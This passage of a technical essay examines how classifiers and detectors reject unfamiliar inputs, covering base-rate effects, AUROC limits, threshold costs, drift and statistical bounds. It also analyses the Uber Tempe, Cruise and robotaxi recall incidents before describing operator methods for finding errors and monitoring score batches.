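Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for systems that search computer logs for signs of intruders. In the example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. If the system flags 0.1% of harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it can flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw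 mostly false alarms would start ignoring all of them.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with real data. Their detector flags sharp two-minute moves in the price of stock-index futures as signs of economic announcements, and they checked the flags against official records. On the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every time window contained an announcement, so every flag was correct. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of windows contained one, and 91% of flags were correct. In a third group, 10.5% of windows contained one, and 18.3% of flags were correct.

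The average of the first two results would suggest 95.5% for the third group, but the formula gives 17.7%. Huang and colleagues calculated that figure using the third group's detection rate, which an operator wouldn't have, but the average rate from the other two groups would still have given about 20%.

The share of unknowns can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's flags would be right, but only 13% of the flags from the paper's ensemble of several detectors would be, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

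In the image service, the detector raises the share of accepted inputs that are known only from 99.90% to 99.94%. It stops 400 unknown inputs a day but also rejects almost 50,000 known ones. That may be acceptable for a phone app that can ask for another photograph, but not for a hospital where a doctor has to look at each rejection. Some false rejections are useful, though, because detectors tend to reject known images that the classifier would have mislabelled.

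### From AUROC to error rates

AUROC can be converted to error rates if we assume a shape for the scores. The simplest assumption is that unfamiliarity scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for known and unknown inputs. Let d be the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The difference between a random unknown score and a random known one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

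$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad R_u = \Phi(d - z)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x, and z is how far the threshold lies above the mean score of known inputs. The false rejection rate is 5% at z = 1.645 and 0.1% at z = 3.09. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33.

| AUROC | Unknowns caught at 5% false rejection | At 1% | At 0.1% |
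|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

For the image service, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 752 of the 1,000 daily unknowns at a false rejection rate of 5%, but only 1.5% of the inputs it rejected would be unknowns. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, about 18% of the rejected inputs would be unknowns, but the detector would miss 778 of the 1,000.

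Real scores need not have equal spreads, and the spread matters a great deal at strict thresholds. These three invented detectors all have an AUROC of 0.91:

| Spread of unknown scores, compared with known ones | Unknowns caught at 5% false rejection | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 75% | 48% |
| Equal | 60% | 12% |
| Half as wide | 39% | 0.07% |

An operator can't tell from AUROC alone how many unknowns a strict threshold will catch. For one network and one set of unknowns, *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.80 for the maximum logit. Yet both accepted 49% of unknowns at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs.

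### Choosing a threshold by cost

An operator could instead choose the threshold that makes mistakes cheapest overall. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for this. Let c_k be the cost of rejecting a known input, c_a the cost of answering an unknown one, and c_r the cost of rightly rejecting an unknown one. The system should reject an input x when

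$$r(x) + (c_a - c_r)\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,g(x) > c_k$$

Here r(x) is the expected loss from mislabelling x if it belongs to a known class, and g(x) is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which is the frequency of inputs like x among unknowns divided by their frequency among known inputs. If there are no unknowns, α is zero and the rule becomes Chow's rule.

For example, suppose every rejection costs 1 because a person has to review it, and answering an unknown input costs 101. To keep the arithmetic simple, also suppose the classifier never confuses known classes, so r(x) is zero. The table gives the best threshold for a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and equal spreads.

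| Share of unknowns | Reject if g(x) is above | Known inputs rejected | Unknowns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.08% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.6% | 57% |
| 1% | 1 | 12% | 88% |

At the true share of unknown inputs, 0.1%, the best threshold costs the service about 60,000 a day, compared with 101,000 for accepting everything. But if the operator thinks the share α is 1% and sets the threshold accordingly, the cost is about 136,000, which is more than accepting everything costs. Overestimating the extra cost of answering an unknown input by a factor of ten has almost the same effect, because the rule multiplies that cost by α/(1 − α).

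The rule therefore needs numbers that operators seldom have. Krumpl and colleagues treat the share of inputs from unknown categories in deployment as unknown. Franc and colleagues point out that the losses from different outcomes are hard to set because they often come in different units, such as a reviewer's time and an injury to a patient. The loss from assigning an unknown input to a known category also depends on what the input is. Mistaking an unfamiliar flower for a rose matters less than mistaking an unfamiliar poisonous plant for a salad leaf, and nobody can set a loss for a category they haven't thought of.

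The rule also needs g(x), which requires knowing the distribution of the unknowns. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, reach a similar rule for an operator with a limited rejection budget, and say that one can hardly expect ready access to that distribution. Fixing one error rate and minimising the other doesn't avoid the problem, because the best solution is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which depends on the same distribution (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026).

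Franc and colleagues propose setting limits instead of costs. The operator might require the system to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones, then minimise labelling errors among the known inputs it accepts. The operator doesn't need to know what share of inputs are unknown, but still needs examples of unknown inputs to check the 20% limit.

Their synthetic example shows why limits can be more useful than a summary score. Of the three detectors, A had the highest AUROC (0.88) and C the lowest (0.76), but C ranked first on a summary score that also counts correct labels. C could not operate at the required limits. B ranked second on both scores but made fewer labelling errors than A (14.3% against 15.7%).

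### Metrics that include an operating point

Dhamija and colleagues designed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve to show the choices available to an operator. For each threshold, the vertical axis shows the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, and the horizontal axis shows the unknown acceptance rate. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, a threshold of 0.97 accepts neither aeroplane and labels one of the two dogs correctly, which gives the point (0%, 50%). Lowering the threshold to 0.70 gives (50%, 100%).

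The curve comes from face recognition, where a system must identify people on a list and reject strangers. It doesn't depend on how many unknowns the test contains, and it shows performance at strict thresholds. Dhamija and colleagues tested a digit classifier, trained without negatives, on digits and on Devanagari characters that it should reject. When the threshold let through 10% of the Devanagari characters, the classifier accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. That share fell to 8% when the threshold let through 1% of the characters, and to zero at 0.1%.

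Bisgin and colleagues complain that many papers reduce the curve to one number without explaining the calculation. They assume the number is usually the area under the curve, which averages over thresholds and so hides the collapse in performance at strict thresholds.

Cruz and colleagues have a different objection, which is that reading a threshold off the curve requires the test unknowns, and an operator won't have those. Their measure, operational open-set accuracy, makes the choice of threshold part of the test:

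1. The researchers take a validation set of known images and a "surrogate" set of unknown ones.
2. They find the threshold θ with the highest value of

$$w \cdot \text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-w) \cdot \text{URR}(\theta)$$

3. They apply that threshold to new known images and to different unknowns, and report the value of the same formula.

CCR is the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly, URR is the share of unknown images that it rejects, and w is the weight given to known images, usually their share of the data.

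Cruz and colleagues also introduced a rejection score, PostMax, which divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector and converts the result to a probability. When they chose the threshold using a difficult surrogate set, PostMax beat four other scores on every test set. When they chose it using easier unknowns and tested on difficult ones, PostMax had lower operational accuracy than the maximum softmax probability (0.634 against 0.673), despite a better AUROC (0.77 against 0.73) and a lower FPR95. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures this difference, because neither uses the threshold that the operator would have chosen.

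This makes operational accuracy the more realistic measure, but the surrogate unknowns are still known unknowns, and the result depends on how well they represent the real ones. The usual weight also works badly when unknowns are rare. Unknowns made up between a third and five sixths of the images in the main tests, but in the image service w would be 0.999, so catching every unknown could add at most 0.001 to the score. Wrongly rejecting 0.1% of known inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly would cancel that gain. The best threshold would then reject almost nothing, unless the operator gave unknowns more weight, which means estimating how much harm they cause.

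### Error rates that change over time

A sensible threshold may not keep giving the same results, because the share of unknowns can change. If it rises from 0.1% to 1%, the image service accepts 6,000 unknowns a day instead of 600, even though both of its error rates stay the same. Total rejections rise by only 6%, from 50,350 to 53,500, so an operator monitoring them could easily miss the change.

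The unknown acceptance rate can also change without any change to the system, because it is an average over categories. Suppose a detector accepts 10% of easy unknowns and 80% of difficult ones. If 90% of unknowns are easy, it accepts 17% overall. If new products or species reverse the proportions, it accepts 73%.

Systems falsely reject more known inputs when those inputs change. Ships broadcast their identity through a radio system called AIS, but nothing in a message proves who sent it. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that recognises transmitters by small imperfections in their signals and rejects those that haven't been enrolled. A threshold set for a 5% false rejection rate produced a rate of 20.9% on signals recorded at least ten days later, even though the AUROC on those signals was 0.956. Resetting the threshold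 with the first quarter of the known ships' later traffic reduced the rate to 5.3%, and the detector still caught 88.8% of unknown transmitters.

A mathematical guarantee gave little protection against this drift. At one threshold, the guaranteed average was at least 21,000 transmissions before a false alarm, provided the signals kept the same distribution. In the later recordings, Abdul Razak and colleagues measured about 108.

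Strict thresholds are proportionally more sensitive to drift. In the normal model, if known inputs come to look half a standard deviation more unfamiliar, a false rejection rate of 5% rises to 12.6%, a factor of 2.5, while a rate of 0.1% rises to 0.48%, a factor of nearly 5. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found a far more severe failure in malware detection when the harmless files changed. A neural network caught 99.92% of malware while flagging 0.1% of harmless files when the harmless software was built with familiar programming tools. When it was built with tools absent from the network's training, the AUROC was still 0.958, but the network gave 18% of the harmless files a malware score above 0.999. It caught no malware at any threshold meant to flag 1% or less of these harmless files.

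AUROC can stay high even when a fixed threshold fails, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all scores shift by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold now divides them at a different point in that order. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a detector of AI-written text had an AUROC of 0.908 on a new kind of text, but its default threshold was badly wrong there. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) points out that even with an AUROC of 1, there can be almost no gap between the two groups' scores for a threshold to sit in. A slight drift could then close that gap.

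Resetting the threshold doesn't always fix a detector. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detector for an experimental installation. On later data, the detector raised three or four false alarms an hour. A version retrained on 2017 data kept its intended false alarm rate on data from 2019 but no longer detected attacks well. Incomplete network records may have been part of the reason.

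Operators can measure false rejections by reviewing what the system rejects, but the unknown inputs it accepts are not flagged for review. For malware classifiers, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) says the model's own confidence is the only signal of decision quality available after release. The system uses that same confidence to decide whether to accept an unknown input. The paper also notes that attackers adapt and harmless software evolves, so both error rates can drift together.

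### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a detector rejects all n unknown images in a test. If its true unknown acceptance rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 images without a failure, the rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. A single accepted image raises the number needed for 0.1% to about 4,700. Small test sets therefore can't support claims about very low error rates. In one of their tests on photographs, Dhamija and colleagues had 4,500 unknown images and gave no result for an acceptance rate of 0.01%. Accepting one image would already have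 meant a rate of 0.02%.

The bound holds only if the test images are a random, independent sample of the unknown inputs the system will receive. Images from one category are not independent if the detector tends to accept or reject the whole category. If a detector rejected all 49,000 images in SSB-hard, the OpenOOD test set, the bound would be 0.006% based on the number of images, but about 0.3% based on the number of categories, which is 980. Even the 0.3% bound applies only to categories drawn in the same way from the same collection.

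No one can draw a random sample from categories that haven't appeared yet. Suppose 3,000 test images cover the kinds that will make up 90% of future unknowns, and the detector rejects them all. It probably accepts fewer than 0.1% of images of those kinds, but it might accept every image of the other kinds, so the overall rate of wrongly accepted unknowns could be as high as 10.09%. If the detector rejected 30,000 test images of the same kinds, that limit would fall only to 10.01%.

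*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) calls testing computer vision systems with test sets "ineffective", and says the same of detectors of unfamiliar inputs. This claim is too broad for an operator who can sample from a stable stream of real inputs, since the rule of three is valid there. But it is a fair objection to any claimed acceptance rate for unknown unknowns, because the test has to leave out the categories that matter most.

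Sampling real inputs also has limits when unknowns are rare. The image service accepts 949,650 inputs a day, of which 600, or about one in 1,600, are unknown. If the operator checks 1,000 accepted inputs at random, there is a 53% chance of finding no unknowns. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or about 2,800 accepted unknowns a day, which is nearly three times the total number of unknowns the service receives.

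## Records of deployed systems that met something unforeseen

An accident involves inputs that nobody chose, unlike a test set, whose categories someone has to select. Investigators have published moment-by-moment records of what the system computed for only a few accidents. Two of the most detailed records, from Tempe and San Francisco, concern a person, which the systems already had a category for, in a situation that the software made no proper provision for.

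### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and the table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

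| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the system predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
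| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). The label largely determined how the system predicted the object would move. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It had no such prediction for "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the system also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road.

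So the system had a rejection option and used it several times. The weakness was in the fallback, which treated an unknown object as one that would not move. None of the benchmarks described earlier would have exposed this, because they would have counted "other" as a correct rejection if the woman had belonged to an unknown category, whatever the car did next.

The software also did not explicitly account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

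The car could have stopped in time if the system had started braking when it first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 48 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph travels about 26 metres while the braking builds up and another 16 before it stops, or 42 metres in all. The system didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer stop the car within the limits.

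The system then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is the familiar trade-off between the two error rates. After the pause, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The main fallback was the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber had also deactivated the car manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

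"Pedestrian" was a known class, and the people involved expected jaywalking. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that imitated them. The record therefore doesn't support calling this an unknown unknown, although the software did not provide for jaywalking. The case does show that a system can register an object as unknown and still drive into it.

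Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the revised system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes addressed this crash, but very weak evidence that the system would handle another situation its designers had not anticipated, because Uber chose the changes after seeing the crash it tested them on.

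### A person under the car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributes this second movement to the collision detection software, which misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

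The engineering firm Exponent traced the error further back in a root-cause analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

1. The system tracked both the woman and the other car correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own, so it did not consider that they might hit each other.
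2. As she tumbled, the label "pedestrian" came and went. The system eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, but it slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her.
3. To work out where the impact had been, the collision detector used the latest tracking data. The laser scanners could see only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the detector placed her beside the car.
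4. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, which was to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map kept it from accepting its position.

Cruise had planned for unidentified objects more sensibly than Uber. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for people outside vehicles. Exponent therefore concluded that losing the label "pedestrian" did not contribute to the dragging.

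A rejection system cannot work if it assumes that one of the listed answers must be right, and this system seems to have assumed that about where the impact was. The published parts of the analysis list four answers (front, rear, left side and right side) and mention no option for "unclear". Much of the analysis is redacted, so such an option may have existed. If it didn't, a careful rule for unknown objects could not have helped, because the system was wrong about where the impact was rather than what the object was.

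The dragging ended because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, which put the car into a degraded state and made it stop. The dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis of the published reports by a specialist in automated vehicle safety. The wheel check worked without identifying the person. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

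Cruise employees said it was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to have tracked the woman, and the chief executive called the event an "edge case". Koopman objects that nobody needed to foresee this exact sequence. He argues that the woman might just as easily have noticed the other car and run back across the taxi's path, and that a car that has just hit an unidentified object should at least wait for remote staff before moving.

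Koopman's argument is convincing for the second movement. "Something has hit the car and the system has lost track of it" is a broad and predictable category, even if the events leading to it are unusual. It is less clear whether the first impact could have been avoided. Exponent concluded that it may have been unavoidable, but Koopman reads a passage of the same analysis as showing that immediate braking would have prevented it. The pedestrian landed about 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. If the brakes could deliver 0.9 g, the car would need 3.8 metres to stop, and a delay of a third of a second would use up the remaining distance.

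In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. By that estimate, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5% (at one per 100 million miles) and 39% (at one per 10 million). On its own, one event in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

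Cruise narrowed that range using past driving data and simulations of "comparable circumstances". This is a reasonable way to estimate the risk of the same failure recurring, but somebody had to decide which circumstances were comparable, so the estimate doesn't cover other unusual impacts that the software might misjudge.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Recent recalls of driverless cars are not evidence about unknown categories, although they can resemble it. The closest candidate is an incident without a crash on 20 June 2026, when an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones marked the scene. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 affected vehicles and describes a defect that sounds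 like a failure to handle an unknown category, since the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

The same filing, however, describes the remedy as an update that "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke, so the system was already meant to handle smoke, even if not smoke this thick or in this setting. Regulators had also complained about such failures before the recall. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes the top US auto safety official on a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, and The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* lists smoke and flares among the things those vehicles had failed to recognise.

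On 20 April 2026, an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That was the wrong response, even though the car had detected the hazard. As in Tempe, an operator would have learned little from a good hazard-recognition score about what the car would do.

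Waymo's cars have also had trouble with something familiar, road closures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs, and seven that drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction on a single day in May. All its driverless vehicles had new software by the end of June. Yet Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo later issued two more recalls, affecting all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo already knew well by then that closed lanes were a hazard, so identifying a category and updating the software doesn't guarantee that the problem is solved.

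### Eye clinics and computer networks

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does reject some inputs, a Google tool used in Thailand to look for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system rejected images below its quality standard without assessing them. In the first six months of use, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images.

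Poor lighting in the clinics was one reason the system refused images. A refusal could mean sending the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy. These images still showed retinas, so this was mainly covariate shift. An operator who had tested the system only on well-lit photographs would have badly underestimated the workload. The figure doesn't measure how the system treated unfamiliar diseases, since a sharp photograph of an eye condition missing from the training data could pass the quality check.

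The problem has a longer history in network security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson examined why operators used so few of the many machine-learning intrusion detectors that researchers had published. They attributed this partly to machine learning being much better at finding activity similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter has plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an intrusion detector meant to catch novel attacks has examples only of normal traffic and must assume that anything different is hostile.

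Normal traffic varies so much that the assumption that unusual traffic is malicious constantly fails. A new application or a misconfigured machine can look as strange as an attack, and each false alarm takes an analyst's time, which is a serious burden because attacks are rare. Sommer and Paxson also pointed to a "semantic gap" between detecting that traffic is unusual and telling the operator whether it is harmful.

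In Canale's malware tests, described earlier, the detector failed when ordinary software came from unfamiliar programming tools, so the objection still holds for newer detectors, at least on harmless software. Measurements on new families of attacks are harder to interpret. Researchers usually create a "new" family by removing a known one from the training data. This is a fair test of generalisation, but somebody has already caught and labelled that family, and the collection would not include an attack that every detector accepted.

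### What never reaches the record

Accident records are selective in the same way. Investigators reconstructed the changing labels in Tempe because a woman died. If she had crossed a few seconds earlier, the system could have produced much the same sequence of labels and driven past her, leaving no public record. Incident databases can therefore show that wrong acceptances happen, but their counts are minimums, probably far below the true number.

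Even a recorded case can be hard to find, because its official description may not suggest an unidentified object. Anyone who sorted crashes by the NTSB's probable cause would file Tempe under driver distraction, and Cruise's recall concerns a "collision detection subsystem". The information about what each system registered exists, but extracting it takes a long technical report, which most incidents never get.

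Companies also write many of the reports themselves. Cruise's first report on the San Francisco crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with NHTSA. When it reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four that needed more detail about its driving system's role.

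Someone studying unfamiliar inputs would need those details. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate found no proof, in the evidence it had reviewed by January 2024, that employees had tried to mislead regulators. But *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that the company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. Koopman had recommended assuming that the reports Cruise commissioned put events in the most favourable light possible, which seems a sensible way to read any operator's account of its own failure.

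Even honest incident reports would omit how often the system had encountered the same hazard. Zoox states that its smoke incident was the only one of its kind it had experienced. One failure would be a good record if its cars had met similar smoke a thousand times, but a 100% failure rate if they had met it only once. Fleet size and miles driven aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth, because smoke of that kind isn't spread evenly over the road network.

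Such encounters are even harder to count because people define the category after they know what went wrong. Cruise employees thought of a person struck by another car and thrown over it into the taxi's lane, which sounds like a freak event. The recall describes a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. That category also includes someone who has tripped, which few engineers would call an insane hypothetical. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the narrower one makes the crash look unforeseeable and such encounters extremely rare, while the broader one makes the crash look like an oversight.

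By 2025, everyone in the driverless car industry had reason to anticipate a person lying near a car. In May of that year, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) disclosed that its cars might, in rare cases, move off from a stop without continuing to detect a person lying right beside them. Zoox had a separate system to detect impacts and alert remote staff, but it could help only after the car had hit the person.

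## What operators can do when rejection is imperfect

Operators have reason to look for a system's mistakes deliberately rather than wait for accidents to reveal them. Random checks seldom find the mistakes that matter. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech classifier that misclassifies 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones, when about one web page in a thousand is hateful. An inspector would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

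### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to design the scheme mentioned earlier, which paid online workers to find such pages. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether a page had fooled the classifier. When the researchers showed the classifier's label immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had labeled offensive, because those were easier to find. The final design had a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier labeled harmless, and paid up to 50 cents for each one.

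For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were real errors, compared with 9% of pages in an ordinary quality check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These figures overstate the workers' advantage, because workers could see the classifier's label and discard a page before submitting it. The severity of the errors is better evidence. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, but unsure in most of those from the ordinary check.

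The errors the workers found also formed patterns. A model trained on some of them did well on the rest but poorly on errors from the ordinary check, so the two methods exposed different weaknesses. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance by approximating the model's confident predictions with readable rules and challenging them to find exceptions. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest to find photographs that image classifiers mislabelled.

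People can find only examples that already exist and that they think to look for. They may think of unusual targets of hate speech (Attenberg and colleagues mention dwarves and data miners), but they cannot find a slur that nobody has coined yet.

### Searching data the operator already has

The guided search of Lakkaraju and colleagues doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. It looks for confident errors in a pool of unlabelled inputs.

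1. The operator picks a class where mistakes are costly, such as "cat", and collects the inputs that the classifier assigned to it with confidence above 0.65.
2. An algorithm groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence.
3. A person labels one input from each group.
4. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a group for the person to sample from. It favours groups where many checks have found errors, with a bonus for groups that have had few checks.

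Each group has fewer errors left as the search proceeds, so older results get less weight. A result recorded when 80 inputs remained in a group has half its original weight once 40 remain.

In one of four experiments, the classifier had trained only on black dogs and non-black cats. The search concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and checked few of the white cats. When it could check 20% of the pool, it did better than sampling at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the inputs least like the training data.

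This works only if errors cluster and the available features distinguish them. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, add that the reward is the same for a near-duplicate of a known error as for a new kind of error, so the search tends to stay where it first found errors. On a cat-and-dog dataset, the best policy under that reward returned mostly tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead base the reward for each discovery on how much of the pool resembles it but not earlier discoveries. Their method found more varied errors, though it still fell well short of a search given every error in advance.

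Neither method suits very rare categories. The image service described earlier accepts about 600 unknown inputs a day among 950,000, so a pool of 10,000 accepted inputs would contain about six unknowns. If each came from a different category, they would not form a cluster.

### Detecting a change in a batch

A group of scores can reveal a rise in the share of unknown inputs that no single score could. Suppose unfamiliarity scores follow N(0, 1) for known inputs and N(2, 1) for unknown ones. A score of 1 fits both equally well. The average of 100 scores typically varies by only about 0.1 from batch to batch. If the share of unknowns rises from 1% to 20%, the expected average rises from 0.02 to 0.40, an increase of nearly four times the usual variation. If the share rises only to 3%, the expected average rises to 0.06, which is too small a change to distinguish from that variation.

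Larger batches make smaller changes detectable. If unknowns rose from 0.1% to 1% of inputs, the average would rise by 0.018. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would catch this 95% of the time with batches of about 70,000 inputs, which the image service receives in under two hours. But a slight change in lighting that made every known input look 0.018 standard deviations less familiar would set off the same alarm.

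Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, tested batch monitoring with an ImageNet classifier and 166 categories that it had not trained on. Each test was a stream of 4,000 images. Unknowns made up 1% of the first half and between 2% and 25% of the second, and the monitor had to report when the share changed. The simplest monitor tracked the average softmax confidence of each batch of 100. Better ones also used the spread of the scores, for example through the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions:

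$$KL = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\mu - m}{s}\right)^2 + v - 1 - \log v\right], \qquad v = \left(\frac{\sigma}{s}\right)^2$$

Here m and s are the usual mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are those of the new batch. Suppose confidence usually has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A batch with a mean of 0.78 and the usual spread has a divergence of only 0.005. If its standard deviation is 0.28, the divergence is about 0.15, so the monitor can react to a few very low scores that hardly move the average. (Jafarzadeh and colleagues adjusted the calculation because confidence can't exceed 1.)

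Monitoring the distribution of scores clearly worked better than monitoring their average. But with the threshold set to give no false alarms, even the best monitor missed the change in 5.68% of tests. No monitor always reported the change on time, even when a quarter of the later images were unknown. Jafarzadeh and colleagues attribute this to unknown images whose features overlap with those of known ones, the same problem that causes detectors to fail on single inputs. They also reject the simpler policy of retraining whenever an image scores low, because even training images sometimes score low and the system would never stop retraining.

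### Betting that something has changed

Fixed monitors work best when somebody has guessed what kind of change to expect. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor revise its guess as data arrive. Before each input, it chooses a function f that should score higher if its current guess is right. It then compares the new input's score with the average score of a calibration set from before any change. If r is the difference and λ the size of the bet, the monitor's accumulated "wealth" is

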